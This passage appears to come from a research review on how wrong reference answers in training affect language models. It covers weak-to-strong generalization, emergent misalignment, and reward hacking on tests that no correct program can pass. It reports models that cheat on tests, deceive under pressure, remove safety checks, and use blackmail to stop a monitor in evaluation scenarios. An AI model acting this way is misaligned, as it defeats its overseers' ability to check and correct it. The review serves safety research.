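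|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 950 | 990 |
| 200 | 950 | 850 |

If only exact matches earn a reward, a model earns more by repeating the error than by answering correctly when more than half of the group's keys contain the error. SFT has no such threshold, and the model learns to repeat the error as often as it appears in the data. Scattered misprints form no group. A model can memorise them one by one if training repeats the questions, but that would not help it predict the key for a new question.

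#### Objections

A perfect score doesn't show that a model has learned to predict its annotators. It might answer truthfully in general and have learned one exception, such as leaving DISTINCT out of SQL queries, which would not lead it to repeat the annotators' mistakes about medicine. A single recurring error seems more likely to teach an exception like this than a general model of the annotators. The argument that a model has learned to predict its annotators is stronger when the answer key contains many different errors that all reflect the same people's beliefs.

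Another objection is that a model may already distinguish true answers from false ones before this training, so the training only has to bring that ability out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) supports this view. It fine-tuned each model on labels the model had generated itself, chosen so that the model could predict each label from the others. This worked as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

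This approach can also pick out something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested related methods on datasets with a very noticeable feature besides truth, and all the methods did worse. What people typically believe could be such a feature.

Developers could instead try to penalise a reporter for predicting people's judgements. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that still relies only on what a person could see but picks at random among the situations that fit the video.

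### Evidence from weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how far strong models copy the errors of weaker ones. They trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovers:

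$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap between them, and a student that copies its supervisor exactly has recovered none of it.

On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to learning from undesirable references.

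The students copied some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that point requires correct labels.

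Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This counts against the simplest form of the labeller-prediction argument, in which a more capable model should be better at predicting its labeller's mistakes. Copying also fell when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

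A smaller experiment suggests that the kind of error matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal features for a set of science questions. In one version, a student classifier learned from the labels of a supervisor that used only some of the student's features. The supervisor's errors were predictable from those features, so the student could reproduce them exactly and did little better than the supervisor. In another version, they randomly flipped correct labels until the labels were no more accurate than that supervisor's. The student then became much more accurate than its labels, because the random errors partly cancelled out.

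The main results may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, but human mistakes may be easier because the large model was trained on much text reflecting human beliefs and mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and human supervision of more capable models.

Later theoretical work also finds that the structure of errors matters. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear models in which a student inherits its teacher's errors on the patterns the student learns well and strongly dampens them on the rest. Anything the teacher cannot represent limits what the student can achieve. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that supervisors' errors and the overlap between them are not enough to predict a student's performance, because each student picks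 up only some of the errors.

Developers can reduce copying in several ways. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that they should avoid training a strong model for too long on weak labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. In reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues, whose Llama model had memorised wrong labels, found that SFT on explicit reasoning beforehand allowed such models to generalise despite noisy rewards, but SFT on the same prompts without the reasoning did not.

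### Emergent misalignment from incorrect answers

Training on wrong answers in one subject can change a model's behaviour in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, and the model began to give malicious responses to unrelated prompts. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, extended the experiment to wrong answers and bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and answer each question correctly, obviously incorrectly and subtly incorrectly. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one field at a time and tested it on 44 prompts designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. A response counted as misaligned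 if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every set of incorrect answers caused misalignment, and the correct sets did not. Subtly incorrect answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously incorrect ones. One model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

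A model can become misaligned without copying bad text. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned even though the grader supplied only a score. This resembles training with a wrong answer key, except that the grader rewarded inaccurate answers in general rather than one particular answer per question.

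To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned responses up to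 62% of the time.

#### The share of bad answers

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o, varying the share of bad answers from 10% to 90%. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added deliberately bad medical answers to an ordinary instruction dataset. They measured honesty by whether a model's answers under pressure contradict its answers in a neutral setting.

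| Study | Model and subject | Bad answers needed for a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, finance, health and law | More than 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | No effect even at 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 1% |

The 1% figure needs caution because the effect differed between models. With that share of bad answers, Qwen's honesty score was 25% below the original model's, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell by only 8%. On a separate test, Llama's deception rate showed no steady trend. It was 25.7% with no bad answers, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The results from Ouyang and colleagues also need caution. They warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% bad answers, but their own alignment results contradict this.

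#### Reversal and replication

Wang and colleagues quickly reversed the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, almost no misaligned responses remained. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of responses misaligned, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct answers from another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without undoing the tendency to write insecure code.

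Such fast reversals may partly reflect superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and then trained models alternately on good and bad data. Most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length.

Stopping training early may prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so in most cases developers can avoid the misalignment and keep over 90% of the task performance. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

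But smaller models are not always safe. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned responses over 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. Different tests may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that some tests do not separate misalignment from a loss of ability. They compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

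### Deliberate and accidental errors

Most of these experiments used answers that a model had deliberately made bad, often throughout the dataset. Ordinary wrong references are usually scattered among correct ones, and their writers were trying to be right. If the persona explanation is correct, this difference matters a great deal, because a malicious persona fits 6,000 bad answers much better than it fits a dataset in which 95% of the answers are careful and correct. Scattered mistakes would more plausibly teach a model to be somewhat careless.

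In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from real software. Some of the models gave misaligned responses, but these models had also become incoherent, and training on good human-written data had much the same effect. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of responses were misaligned. The persona feature that was highly active after training on deliberately bad answers was not very active after this training.

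This suggests that accidental errors are much less dangerous, especially since most answers in these datasets were flawed. However, incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the coherent models may have had little time to learn from the errors. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

Hu and colleagues' results for mathematics are mixed. Llama's deception rate was 24.0% after training on correct solutions, 24.3% after subtly wrong ones and 31.1% after severely wrong ones. Subtle mistakes, which are the hardest for an audit to catch, made almost no difference to the deception rate. But training on wrong mathematics lowered the score on one part of the honesty test from 56.9 to 34.3 and raised the score on another part.

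Increased activity in the persona feature may be an early sign of harm. When 5% of the answers in a dataset were deliberately bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned responses, but the feature had become more active. Nobody seems to have checked whether 5% accidental errors have the same effect.

Findings from deliberately bad data probably apply better to undesirable reference answers that share a fault, such as flattery, because these also push a model in one direction. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between an assistant and a mixture of ordinary and biased users, then trained the assistant on the conversations and the users' feedback. The assistant became noticeably less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. This can happen without any annotator intending harm, as long as users reward answers that agree with them.

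### Tests that no correct program can pass

In programming, a faulty reference can reward a model for evading the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such cases deliberately by changing the tests. If the task description implies that a function should return 4 for the input 2, but the test expects 5, no correct program can pass, though one that treats that input as a special case or interferes with the test still can. Accidental faults can create the same situation, as with the model-written tests that rejected even the reference solution.

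A test that contradicts the task description rewards a program for departing from what the user asked, which developers call reward hacking. If one rollout in a group adds a special case to pass the test and the others follow the description, GRPO reinforces the special case. A wrong number in an answer key, by contrast, can reward an honest mistake.

To measure effects on other behaviour, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat. They then tested the model in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Their overall misalignment score combined the results of these two scenarios with eight measures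 from an automated audit.

The models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose as they cheated more often. In some runs, the model never learned to cheat and its score did not rise, so the incorrect tests did no broad harm unless the model learned to exploit them.

When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This suggests that the broader harm comes from the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour. However, another group found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model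 then described cheating more favourably, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of cheating models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

Wang and colleagues found narrower effects. A version of o3-mini that cheated on about 80% of programming tasks gave no misaligned responses to their 44 prompts. But it more often claimed to have answers that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking can begin during supervised fine-tuning, grow sharply in later reinforcement learning and spread to new kinds of task.

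Jose and Stastny's training set was extreme, because every problem had incorrect tests and the prompt pointed to the exploits. A few faulty tests among thousands of sound ones would give a model far less incentive to cheat, but the danger also depends on how it cheats. Adding a special case for one faulty test earns nothing on other problems, whereas ending the program before any test runs would work on the sound ones too. The model could first be rewarded on a single faulty test for an exploit that works throughout the dataset.
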